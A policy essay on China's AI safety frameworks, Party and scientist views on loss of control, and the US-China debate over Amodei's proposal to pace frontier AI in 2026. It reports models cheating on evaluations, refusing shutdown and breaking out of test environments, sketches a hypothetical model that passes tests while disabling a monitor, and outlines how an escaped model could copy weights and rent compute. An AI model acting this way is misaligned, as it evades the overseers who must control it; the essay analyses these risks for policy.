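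### Three safety frameworks

On 9 September 2024 TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, published the country's first AI safety framework under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration, the regulator that reviews chatbots before their release. According to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, TC260 wrote that nobody could rule out a future AI obtaining outside resources, copying itself, becoming self-aware and seeking power, and so competing with humans for control. But the stated purpose of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024) was to "promote consensus and coordinated efforts", and developers could ignore the warning without breaking any rule.

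In the second version, from September 2025, TC260 went further and described a sudden and unexpectedly large leap in intelligence, close to an intelligence explosion, after which an AI might start gathering resources and seeking power. The committee also added a principle, "trusted application, preventing loss of control". Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, wrote on the Cyberspace Administration's website that the main aim had changed from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control. China Daily reports that Wang listed humanity's long-term survival alongside national security and social stability as things to protect.

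Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, treat the 2025 version of the framework as a statement of what Chinese technical experts and policy advisers think. They call TC260 the country's most influential AI standards body, and see growing concern there about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models. According to the official announcement, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, the national computer emergency response team took part in the work. The framework is therefore good evidence that the fear of losing control has reached government advisers, but weaker evidence of what the Politburo would give up to reduce the danger.

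By the third version, released on 14 September 2026, TC260 was discussing real models that had cheated on evaluations and refused to shut down, according to OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고*, a Korean article that describes the text in detail. TC260 also sorted risks into five levels and gave agents and robots their own categories. It said developers should give each agent an identity and only the permissions it needs, and a person should approve high-risk actions. When an agent's work ends, the developer should withdraw its credentials and clear away anything still running, since an agent that keeps its passwords can go on acting unnoticed.

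TC260's idea of safety covers much more than loss of control. Its list of risks includes illegal content, "cognitive warfare", damage to cultural diversity and limits on carbon emissions. It also counts foreign export controls that cut off supplies as a risk inherent in AI. An official could therefore act on the 2026 framework by working on any of these other risks.

None of the three versions is a law, though parts of them can become binding later. According to OhmyNews, a framework usually leads to national standards, then to rules for each industry, and finally to company practice. This takes time, and the tests have to exist first. In CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a state radio report, an expert from one of the drafting institutes describes a system in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results and regulators make spot checks. But Wang Zhiwei, an official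 at a Cyberspace Administration centre, admits in the same report that there is still no regular professional testing for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components or the strength of safety guardrails. Testing whether a model has goals of its own is harder than any of these.

### Xi's speech and the Party's theorists

In July 2026 Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that AI should "always remain under human control", as The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports. One of the four points in his speech was to "strengthen risk awareness and ensure safety and controllability". Two months later, China's new AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 adopted the same words as its guiding principle, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). In September Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, called for stronger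 safeguards to keep AI from "getting out of control", according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). A day earlier he had dismissed American warnings as fearmongering.

Xi did not name a capability at which developers should stop, or an agency that could make them stop. He then opposed countries putting their own security above that of others, which Mint took as a jab at American chip controls. Officials can quote the speech to support faster growth as easily as to support more caution.

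Party theorists did not think control was in doubt. In June Yang Jianlei wrote in Red Flag Manuscript, a magazine published by the Party journal Qiushi, that AI has no independent consciousness or values and is ultimately a tool of production. Yang considered the panic about machines replacing people a misunderstanding that could lead to strategic mistakes. Wang Weiguang, president of the University of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, accepted that AI could greatly surpass human thought, but concluded in an essay that Cowhig (2026) translated that humanity can create AI "and will surely also be capable of controlling it". The ability to create something doesn't imply the ability to control it, since people have made computer worms they couldn't stop.

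Others took the danger more seriously. In July, after OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, Zhong Yan wrote on Qiushi's website that more and more people regarded loss of control as a real risk. Zhong also blamed the accident on America's market-led approach, so the story was convenient for the Party.

The strongest statement came on 16 November in Qiushi itself, the theory journal of the Party's Central Committee. As jacquesthibs reports, the article warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Yang's article five months earlier had not allowed for such misalignment. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, calls it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. Officials across China read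 Qiushi to learn what they can safely say, so the article should make it easier for them to raise the subject.

But the article did not call for slowing down, and some may read it as the journal's view instead of a change of policy. The Chinese term, 智能爆发, can also mean a looser "burst" of intelligence. The article came out three days before Xi met Trump in Shenzhen, so it may have been partly a diplomatic signal. If Beijing has changed its policy, evidence should appear in rules and budgets during 2027.

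### The security minister's list

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published his own account of the dangers on 13 September, the day before TC260 released its third framework. HK01's *國安部長撰文列舉AI「6大風險」 包括影響政治安全及大規模洩密* gives his six:

1. hostile forces using deepfakes and automated rumours against the political system;
2. AI that finds software flaws and attacks networks, with Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as examples;
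3. leaks, including by Chinese users who type sensitive information into foreign AI products;
4. foreign technology monopolies and restrictions;
5. laws and regulators that can't keep up;
6. changes in warfare.

The list doesn't include an AI that escapes human control. The Straits Times opinion column *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) points out that Chen doesn't mention extinction either. Chen's job is to look for enemies, so the omission doesn't prove that the leadership disbelieves the other warnings. It could still matter in an emergency, because a ministry with this list in mind might spend the first hours looking for a foreign hacker if a Chinese model began copying itself from server to server.

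### What developers have to do

China's first binding rules covered chatbots. Under regulations from 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration before offering a chatbot to the public. The chatbot must uphold "core socialist values" and may not encourage people to undermine the state. Samm Sacks, writing in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan in November 2026, says the government reviews models mainly to check whether they comply with censorship.

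A technical standard that TC260 issued in February 2024 requires developers to have at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, most of which concern politics, discrimination, business practices and personal rights. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of the harmless ones.

Companies take the rules seriously. In 2023 they held back chatbots for months until the regulator had finished writing the rules. On a visit in the summer of 2026, Sacks found that some firms had withdrawn their AI agents from app stores because they worried about new rules on companion chatbots. That September the Supreme People's Court ruled that makers and sellers of AI systems can be liable for injuries and property damage.

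Rules on AI agents address loss of control more directly. In May 2026 the Cyberspace Administration, the state's economic planners and the industry ministry issued joint guidelines that name "operational loss of control" as a risk. Under the guidelines, developers should get better at detecting, interrupting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior official at the regulator, warned about frontier models that break out of test environments and attack real systems. CNA reports that China has started drafting a mandatory standard for agent safety. It would be the world's first, according to Brian Tse, head of Concordia AI, a safety research group based in Beijing and Singapore.

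Anthropic wants independent monitors inside AI companies, but the regulator has not proposed them. According to The Straits Times, Chinese standards let developers decide whether to commission outside assessments. A frontier-risk report linked to the regulator, also from September and also advisory, recommends evaluations before deployment and covers a catastrophic loss of control over superintelligence.

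The biggest gap is that the 2023 rules apply only to services for the Chinese public. An intelligence explosion would begin inside a laboratory, where developers would use unreleased models to build better ones. OpenAI's July accident happened during an internal test, and one of the two models involved was unreleased. Registration would not have caught a similar accident at a Chinese company. Officials do have informal ways of finding out, such as their talks with the leading companies that summer.

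### Why censorship is a poor test of control

The Chinese government can stop every major chatbot from discussing the Tiananmen Square massacre, but this doesn't show that it has AI well under control, because this kind of training works on what a model says. Developers show the model many sensitive questions, reward the answers that an examiner would accept and penalise the others, until acceptable answers become much more likely. They learn from tests that the model behaves well on questions of that kind, but not why it does.

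Suppose two models both pass the examination. One has come to avoid whatever its developers would object to, while the other pursues some goal of its own and has learned which answers will pass. A list of 2,000 questions can't distinguish them, because both give the same answers. The difference would appear only when the second model had something to gain from misbehaving and expected to get away with it. For example, while managing a company's servers, it might switch off a monitoring program that was slowing it down, without ever mentioning a forbidden subject.

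Refusals can also be largely separate from everything else the model has learned. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to discuss the topics the original avoided. The retrained model reasoned about as well as the original. If the refusals had been closely tied to the model's deeper aims, removing them should have been harder.

Zhong Yan made the related point on Qiushi's website that an AI's behaviour as a whole may be unsafe even if every sentence it produces is safe, because an agent can combine hundreds or thousands of small operations in ways its designers never imagined. If each step has a 99.9% chance of being safe, and the steps are independent, an agent that takes 1,000 steps has a 63% chance of at least one unsafe step. A pass mark of 95% is far too low for an agent with access to a power station, though it is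 adequate for a chatbot that might embarrass someone.

American companies have the same problem. They also use human feedback to discourage bad answers, and a model that refuses to explain how to build a bomb may still have goals nobody intended. Chinese developers have more practice at making models obey a long list of prohibitions, which helps them censor answers and prevent some kinds of misuse but gives them no obvious advantage in controlling a superintelligence.

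### What the laboratories do

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published policies that name dangerous capabilities and set out which safeguards a model needs if it has those capabilities. They also publish long reports on their tests when they release a major model. The policies are voluntary and the companies can rewrite them, but outsiders can at least notice when they do.

In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a risk framework with "yellow lines" for early warning and "red lines" that no model should cross. The laboratory is a state-backed research institute, not one of the companies that build the leading models. It then tested Chinese and American models and found that none had crossed a red line, but some reasoning models had crossed a yellow one for deception or self-replication. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek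 and Alibaba, had signed voluntary safety commitments covering testing and dedicated safety teams. But only 3 of the 13 laboratories in Anthropic's count had published test results by 2025.

Outside ratings place some American companies, but not all, above their Chinese rivals on safety. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the pause letter, gave Anthropic a C+ and OpenAI a C for safety, while DeepSeek and Zhipu (Z.ai) failed. By December both Chinese companies had risen to a D, the same grade as Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. No company got more than a D for its plans to keep control of a superintelligence.

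These grades depend a good deal on what companies disclose. The institute noted that voluntary disclosure is less customary in China, and that companies there rely less on self-regulation because the state already has rules. A Chinese company may do more testing than it publishes, but outsiders can't check the unpublished tests and other laboratories can't learn from them.

Z.ai may be starting to do more. In July 2026 its co-founder Tang Jie told employees that the company would spend two years trying to build AI that improves itself. According to Mint, he also promised "extreme safety governance", including billions of dollars to understand how AI makes decisions. Z.ai doesn't appear to have enough money for that. Its September fundraising left only about $2 billion for anything besides new models and computing infrastructure, so Tang must be counting on money the company doesn't have yet,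 or on research that serves other purposes too.

Incidents so far don't show a clear difference between Chinese and American models. In August 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got past a test environment run by the UK AI Security Institute. American models have done similar things, and in July OpenAI's agents broke into another company's real systems. Lianhe Zaobao points out that one intrusion is a long way from a system that can hold on to resources and stop people from intervening. The published record also reflects who runs tests and reports the results more than whose models are worse.

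### Open weights

Releasing a model's weights helps with some parts of the problem, because outside researchers can look for hidden goals or strange behaviour without the developer's permission. Defenders benefit too. After the July attack, Hugging Face used Z.ai's open GLM-5.2 to work out what had happened, because more tightly restricted American models were less useful.

A developer can't recall a flawed model after releasing its weights, and open weights also make escape easier. TC260's frameworks describe an AI that escapes by copying itself. A closed model would first have to steal its weights from a guarded data centre, whereas an open one could download them.

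An escaped model would still need somewhere to run. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Global Times' *China advances global AI governance on all fronts*. Stored at half a byte each, the parameters alone would take up 1.4 terabytes, the memory of about 18 Nvidia H100 chips. An agent with a stolen credit card could rent that many. The need for hardware therefore makes an escape easier to notice but doesn't prevent it. A superintelligence might need far more chips or, with better algorithms, far fewer.

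A government that feared losing control of a particular model would probably forbid its open release, since it couldn't shut down copies abroad. So far the Chinese state has mostly celebrated open releases.

### Scientists who want restraint

Some of the clearest Chinese warnings come from Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who also heads an AI safety institute in Beijing. On 9 January 2026 People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper, printed a dialogue with him on superintelligence, and China Daily later published an English version, *Superintelligence development* (2026). Zeng argues that even a small mismatch between a superintelligence's goals and human values could grow into a catastrophe. He says that developers should put safety first and shouldn't weaken guardrails to avoid losing capability, and that it is "better to slow down a bit" than to reach a situation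 nobody can reverse.

Zeng thinks training on human feedback will probably fail for superintelligence. The method depends on people judging which of a model's answers is better. They can judge a letter or a short program, but not a plan they don't understand, so a model could be rewarded for answers that only look right. He hopes that AI will instead develop empathy and moral intuition of its own. People would then have to trust a morality they had not written and could not easily check. The Party might like this even less, because an AI with its own conscience could refuse orders.

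Huang Tiejun, whose essay on a "superbrain" appeared in 2015, has been less consistent. According to *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, he and six colleagues published one of the first substantial Chinese papers on the dangers of AGI in 2021, and he signed the 2023 pause letter. He later said that the answer to a sharp spear was a stronger shield, not a blunter spear. Yet the Beijing Academy of AI, which he chairs, has done little safety research. He has long expected AGI around 2045, which may explain why he isn't moving faster on safety.

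Zhou Bowen, who runs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, wants safety and capability to improve at the same rate, which would appear on a graph as a 45-degree line. Neither has an agreed unit, so the rule is more of a slogan than a measurement. But his laboratory does some of the best safety testing in China. The essay is more doubtful about SafeWork-R1, a model he presents as safe by design, because its training looks much like everyone else's.

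Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University, one of the founders of Chinese AI research, said in 2022 that people had already lost control of AI while it was still rudimentary. He meant that neural networks are unreliable and hard to explain. He also thinks a truly intelligent machine needs some freedom and can't obey people completely. Zhang is chief scientist of a company that sells AI security, so he has a commercial reason to stress the danger.

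Most of the statements in the essay were in Chinese, for Chinese audiences, and nobody promoted them abroad. That makes it unlikely that they were for show, as foreigners sometimes suspect of such statements. Scientists avoid contradicting the Party, but they have considerable freedom to say what they think before the leadership has settled a question. People's Daily gave Zeng space, which suggests that his view was at least acceptable, though not necessarily that the leadership shared it.

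The engineers who told Mint that extinction seemed remote were less worried than these scientists. Zilan Qian, of the Oxford China Policy Lab, thinks people at American labs may see more dangerous things. She adds that Chinese researchers don't have the same culture of studying how their work affects society.

### A cautious state and a hurried laboratory

One argument for expecting China to be careful is that the Party wants to stay in power and has no reason to tolerate a machine that might replace it. The Party can also quickly order a company to stop. In 2023 it delayed an entire industry's products while it wrote rules. Courts and lobbyists would make that much harder for American officials.

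The delay was a response to a danger the Party understood well, a chatbot that says things it shouldn't. But a misaligned superintelligence might give only acceptable answers until it no longer had to. The Party's response to Mythos is less reassuring, since a state that fears its rivals may want a capability precisely because it is dangerous. The model alarmed Beijing, which pushed Chinese companies to match it, and in August Z.ai said it had.

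Companies that are catching up also have less room for caution. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, the follower can get ahead only by giving up safety. Suppose safety tests use 2% of an American laboratory's compute. IFP estimates that a leading Chinese laboratory has about a sixteenth as much compute, so the same tests would take 32% of its supply. The Chinese laboratory will almost certainly run fewer of them. American companies might skip them too if they felt a rival close behind, but that would free up a much smaller share of their compute.

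One advantage of being behind is the chance to learn from other people's accidents. By the time a Chinese laboratory builds a model as capable as the one that attacked Hugging Face, it can read an investigation of what went wrong. Wang Lihong's warning and TC260's list of misbehaving models suggest that Chinese regulators already learn this way. But American companies choose what to disclose, and nobody would have time to study an accident if the first sign of trouble was a loss of control. A Chinese company that took the lead would also have no earlier accidents to learn from.

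On present evidence, a superintelligence from a leading Chinese laboratory would be somewhat more likely to escape than one from the most careful American companies, because its makers would probably have tested it less and might release the weights. The difference from the less careful American companies looks small, and no company in either country has shown that it could control such a system. The Chinese government could use its power to make up for some of the missing tests if officials learned of a problem early and understood it. The mandatory standard for agents could help them do so if it covers the models that laboratories use internally to build their successors. If it covers only products, an intelligence explosion could be well under way before a Chinese regulator had any formal reason to investigate.

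## September to December 2026: calls to slow down and the answer "but China"

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, warned in widely shared posts that AI development was accelerating dangerously. On 12 September Dario Amodei proposed that the companies building the most advanced AI, including his own, should slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk soon endorsed the idea. Within two days of Amodei's proposal, American politicians were objecting that a slowdown would help China, while Chinese state media claimed he had designed the plan to hurt the country.

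### What Amodei argued

Amodei wanted to pace AI development, not stop it. He means that companies should take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and that outside evaluators should confirm they have done so. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were so weak that studying their alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the danger. He fears that in 6–12 months a swarm of agents like OpenAI's could take over the entire internet.

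His plan has three steps. First, companies would give independent evaluators the same access as employees. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on speed. They might need exemptions from antitrust law to do this, as NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI* explains. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, chiefly China, that took into account the risk of secret cheating.

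China matters most in the second step. Amodei wrote that democracies can slow down only by the length of their companies' lead, because Chinese projects would otherwise pull ahead. *The Race to What* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes his explanation of why this would be a "grave danger" whether or not the Chinese system obeyed its makers. He wrote that projects associated with the Communist Party "will run the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing", and that if they avoided those risks, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

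Because the American lead over China limits how much the United States can slow down, Amodei wants to keep that lead "as large as possible". *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the machines that make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad. He also wants to stop distillation and make American laboratories harder to steal from.

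The claim about alignment depends on Americans being more careful. The journalist Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, calls that "patently untrue" and points out that OpenAI had just disclosed six more examples of worrying behaviour by its models. Amodei also admits in his own essay that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. A fairer claim is that the most careful American companies publish more safety tests than Chinese ones. That is a reason to prefer that they stay ahead, but it doesn't show that they have the problem under control.

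### What changed in November

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) came out on 30 November. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) lists the five rules he wants Congress to pass:

- companies assess the risks of training and using models internally, as well as of releasing them;
- government agencies or licensed third parties test the models;
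- evaluators work inside the companies;
- a more capable model waits 60–90 days before it helps to improve future models;
- the government can block a model whose abilities pass set limits if the safeguards haven't improved to match.

His requests about China hardly changed, though he now backed three specific export-control bills. He added numbers, writing that American companies are rarely more than 6–12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Anthropic had also begun to slow down on its own. It postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, and it now keeps each new frontier model out of most research on its successors for 14 days.

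One purpose of the postponement was to protect the new model's weights. Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, says in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that it is entirely possible the Chinese government is already stealing weights from American companies. If he is right, a delay spent on security could preserve more of the American lead than it uses up.

Amodei still rejects a full pause because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first" (quoted in Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, 2026). But he also argues that the US is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees and thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei believes. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, thinks slowing down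 isn't enough and has proposed a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control.

### "American killer robots"

The day after the first essay, President Trump responded that the US was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way, because "whoever wins AI wins", as Laurie Chen reported for Reuters. The next day he called the warnings about AI a "sick conspiracy" that pleased only China. His slogan holds only if whoever builds the most powerful AI can control it. Trump's position in September was at least consistent, because he denied that the danger existed.

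CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* reports that Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said the US would "lose the race to China" if Congress rushed AI rules into law, and that he called losing a threat to every American. An AI that escaped control would also threaten every American, so Johnson must think this unlikely, or think that companies can prevent it without new laws. He also treats all rules as if they would cause the same delay, but a duty to report accidents would hardly slow anyone down, unlike a ban on large training runs.

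Senator Ted Cruz said that if there are going to be killer robots, he would "rather they be American killer robots than Chinese killer robots". That preference makes sense if the robots obey their government. But if a robot chooses its own targets, being built in America doesn't make it safer for Americans, who would probably be the people nearest to it. Cruz also takes it for granted that the robots are coming, although how many there are and how well they obey depends partly on how hard the two countries race.

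Voters seem less persuaded by this kind of argument. Wiblin reports that four in five Americans, including almost 80% of Republicans, want to keep AI safety rules even if the rules slow development. The Democrats won at least 250 House seats and 56 Senate seats in November, but overriding a presidential veto takes 290 and 67. Wiblin expects stricter export controls to be among the easiest measures to pass. Congress may therefore widen the lead over China, as Amodei wants, before it passes any rule that would use that lead to slow development.

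### Beijing's replies

On 14 September the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that stoking fear, confrontation and cut-throat competition could only harm the global governance of AI, according to TRT Haber's *Çin, yapay zeka gelişimini yavaşlatma önerisini "Soğuk Savaş taktiği" görüyor*. The state-backed tabloid Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook", written to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. It added that excluding China would itself make a loss of control more likely. The last point has some merit, since Chinese engineers who can't learn from American safety work may repeat American accidents.

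China Daily, a state-run newspaper, accused the American companies of wanting to slow China's advance, win favourable policies at home and keep investors excited. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* quotes the newspaper's comparison of the plan to a club that drafts its membership rules before announcing the guest list. Amodei's plan would weaken China's position before inviting it to negotiate in the third step, which gives Beijing little reason to welcome the invitation. Lorenzo Falcucci, a freelance policy adviser, makes a similar point about tone in *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*. He would rather begin with what both countries stand to lose, as American and Soviet negotiators did in talks on limiting nuclear weapons.

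Chinese officials don't want to slow down either. Leia Wang, a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, told CBS News that Beijing sees a slower pace as an American attempt "to assert its technological dominance". So each government can cite the other as its reason for not slowing down.

### A DeepSeek researcher's fear of Anthropic

A more personal Chinese reply came from Liu Shengyu, who works at DeepSeek on kernels, the low-level programs that run a model's calculations quickly on chips. Irene Zhang translates parts of his 13 September blog post in ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*. Liu expects AI to write kernels as well as he does within a year. He keeps working because he thinks that even if he stopped, other companies' models would improve and end his career.

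He imagines two futures. In one, which he calls communism, AI makes everybody much better off. In the other, which he names after the video game Cyberpunk 2077, a few technology companies keep the best AI for themselves and leave everyone else with weak versions. He thinks Anthropic would bring about the second. He writes that Anthropic controlling the most advanced AI would be as serious as "letting Hitler get the atomic bomb before the Allies".

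His reasoning is close to Amodei's with the countries reversed:

| | Amodei | Liu |
|---|---|---|
| Who must not control the best AI | The Communist Party | Anthropic or OpenAI |
| What they would do with it | Dominate the democracies | Keep it from everyone else |
| Why his own side has to keep building | Chinese projects would pull ahead | Other companies would build it anyway |
| Remedy | A long lead and well-guarded weights | Cheap, open models for everyone |

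In this argument, both men assume that a powerful AI will do what its owner wants, although Amodei also worries that it might not. Their remedies conflict. Anthropic confirms Liu's belief that it wants a monopoly when it keeps its weights private and asks for tighter chip controls, and DeepSeek reduces the lead Amodei is counting on when it gives its weights away.

The fears aren't equally well founded. The Communist Party has an army and a long record of imprisoning its critics, while Anthropic is a company that American courts and Congress can restrain, at least for now. But Liu's worry about a small group controlling a superintelligence is reasonable whichever country the group is in, and some American critics of racing share it.

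Liu speaks only for himself. DeepSeek has not endorsed his post, though by 18 September it had not asked him to delete it either. Several prominent Chinese outlets, including the state-owned Yicai, covered the post sympathetically, and most online comments supported him. Zhang finds that Chinese political analysts tend to look for commercial motives or a coordinated plot behind American policy. When she told a well-travelled Chinese acquaintance that Amodei wants export controls because he sincerely believes democracies must lead in AI, the acquaintance found this almost too simple to be true. She adds that researchers with close American contacts are starting to conclude that their counterparts are simply anti-Chinese. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, such a rise in enmity makes both sides less careful.

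### How large a lead would be enough?

On a trip to Washington, Qian heard several people say that the US would be comfortable with pacing once it was further ahead of China. She asked how far ahead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. In her December essay, she argues that their implicit answer is "the larger, the better", so getting ahead first could become a permanent excuse for not slowing down. She blames six popular beliefs about Chinese strengths for making any measured lead seem unsafe.

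**Talent.** Some well-known researchers have gone back to China, including the heads of AI at Moonshot and Tencent. But of 100 Chinese-born or Chinese-trained AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. Researchers of Chinese origin make up 35.7% of the top AI researchers in the US. Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth as much as American ones. At the end of 2025 DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's staff, though it stayed within months of the frontier with so few people.

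China generates about twice as much electricity as the US. Qian replies that it has less per person and that industry uses almost two thirds of it. Neither figure is strong evidence that China would run short of power for AI, since a data centre needs power in only one place and the government could divert some from factories. Her better argument is that China is short of the advanced chips and memory it needs to use the electricity for AI.

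Chinese and American laboratories start with much the same, mostly Western, training text, despite the claim that China's surveillance system and huge internet companies give it more data. Only about 1.1% of web content is in Chinese, and apps such as WeChat keep outside crawlers away. The laboratories increasingly improve their models with specialised data and practice problems, much of which Chinese laboratories still have to buy.

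The other three beliefs are that China is better at selling AI, at winning users for open-weight models and at spreading AI through its economy. Qian thinks people wrongly treat these as part of the contest at the frontier. Even where they are true, they are an odd objection to pacing, because a pause in training bigger models wouldn't stop American companies from selling the ones they have, and might give them more time to do it.

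Suppose a slowdown makes American companies reach every later level of ability D months late. If China keeps its pace, the US needs a lead of at least D months to avoid falling behind. If a share f of Chinese progress comes from following American work and slows down with it, the US needs a lead of only D × (1 − f) months.

| Slowdown by all American companies | Lead needed if China keeps its pace | Lead needed if half of Chinese progress follows American progress |
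|---|---|---|
| A six-week delay, like Anthropic's | 1.4 months | 0.7 months |
| One wait of 60–90 days | 2–3 months | 1–1.5 months |
| Half speed for a year | 6 months | 3 months |
| Amodei's "extra year or two" | 12–24 months | 6–12 months |

The second row overstates how much one wait would set back research, because people and older models would keep working on it in the meantime. The setback would be larger if companies trained several such models a year, or if each new model made research much faster.

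On Amodei's estimate of a 6–12 month lead, the US could already manage every slowdown in the table except the last, though half speed for a year might use up the whole lead. The last, an extra year or two with no help from Beijing, would require a lead of 12–24 months if China kept its pace. Anthropic said in May that it wanted exactly that lead, so Amodei's wish for a longer one has a definite purpose and size, even if he writes "as large as possible". Finishing the slowdown six months ahead of China, rather than level with it, would add six months to every figure.

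Because American progress has accelerated, slowing down would give up even less of the lead. If the American pace has doubled and the Chinese pace hasn't, American companies could halve their speed and keep their whole lead, because both countries would then be moving at the same rate. METR's estimate for Anthropic suggests that a doubling is plausible, though some of the extra progress will reach China through distillation and copying.

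Trump is the best evidence for Qian's claim. In late September he said the US was ahead by "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. On that figure, American companies could work at half speed for two years before China caught up. But he concluded that the US would not be "putting on brakes", because a leader shouldn't give anything away. Amodei believes the lead is shorter, yet his company has already slowed down. So a lead can be enough for some people, but a longer one probably wouldn't persuade people like Trump, who treat the lead as the goal.

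### What happens if China draws level?

These calculations assume that the danger begins when China catches up. Bauschard, who writes a newsletter on AI and education, questions this. He agrees that the US can't simply stop while China continues, but he calls the "grave danger" of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated" and wants Amodei to say which abilities China would lead in, by how much and for how long. A Chinese system that could disable American weapons, with no American defence against it, would be a real threat, but a Chinese model that topped a ranking for a month would not let China dominate anyone.

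He also doubts that a better model leads directly to military dominance, because drones need minerals, factories, trained engineers and a way to reach the battlefield. This reply is weaker than it looks, because China is very good at making drones. If anything, a Chinese lead in models would be more dangerous than an American lead of the same size, since China already has the factories.

Bauschard mainly objects that Amodei warns of AI escaping human control but imagines it as an obedient weapon when he turns to China. That isn't quite fair, because Amodei's passage covers both possibilities. But Amodei does say little about how a Chinese lead would turn into domination, which affects his whole argument. Democracies could slow down by somewhat more than their lead and catch up later if a lead of a month or two is harmless, but not if an intelligence explosion makes even a short lead permanent.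 In that case, being only slightly ahead when the explosion starts would also be risky.

If the United States did gain a long lead, that could also provoke the kind of preventive attack that Katzke and Futerman describe. Bauschard cites a 2025 report in which FP Analytics warned that if Beijing thought American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan or attack American AI projects before their advantage became lasting.

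### Trump and Xi's "joint guardrails"

American and Chinese officials had already discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, as Bill Bishop's *US-China Strategic AI Dialogue (SAID) Proposal* notes. After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the Chinese government said he and Xi had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI. Trump acknowledged talking about "guardrails", but the White House didn't confirm a new dialogue.

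By September the U.S. and China were discussing AI anyway. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reported that they had just held talks while Trump was still rejecting guardrails in public. After Xi's visit to Washington that week, both governments announced a channel for AI-related incidents, and another round of talks was due in November. The White House also said the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence".

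Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, their third summit of the year. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed on "minimum guardrails" and discussed superintelligence without defining it. Washington had tightened its limits on advanced AI chips just before the meeting. Two months earlier, Trump had called the danger a conspiracy. The day after the summit, he told reporters that the trouble with super intelligence was that "it may be too super", so he and Xi were going to set up "some joint guardrails". But WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he didn't say what the guardrails would be, when the two countries would negotiate them or how they would apply.

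The one specific commitment concerns weapons. According to the US government, both leaders believe that people must be involved in major military decisions made by AI. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how this will work. This commitment could prevent a machine from starting a war by mistake, but it would do little about a system that escapes from a laboratory or one that uses false information to get a general to order an attack.

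Before the guardrails can restrain anybody, the two governments have to decide which systems the rules cover, whether those include models that companies use internally, who checks compliance, and what happens to a country that cheats. Trump's use of "super intelligence" for all AI makes the first decision harder. Even the incident channel needs a definition of an incident. An accident like the attack on Hugging Face would be an obvious case, but a company might not tell its own government in time.

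Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI told CBS News that a coordinated slowdown may be the wrong thing to ask of China. She would start with sharing good practice in cybersecurity and keeping AI away from terrorists. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggests that each country reduce the risks for its own security, whatever the other does. Both ideas require much less trust than a treaty, but neither would stop American politicians from saying China will overtake a country that slows down.

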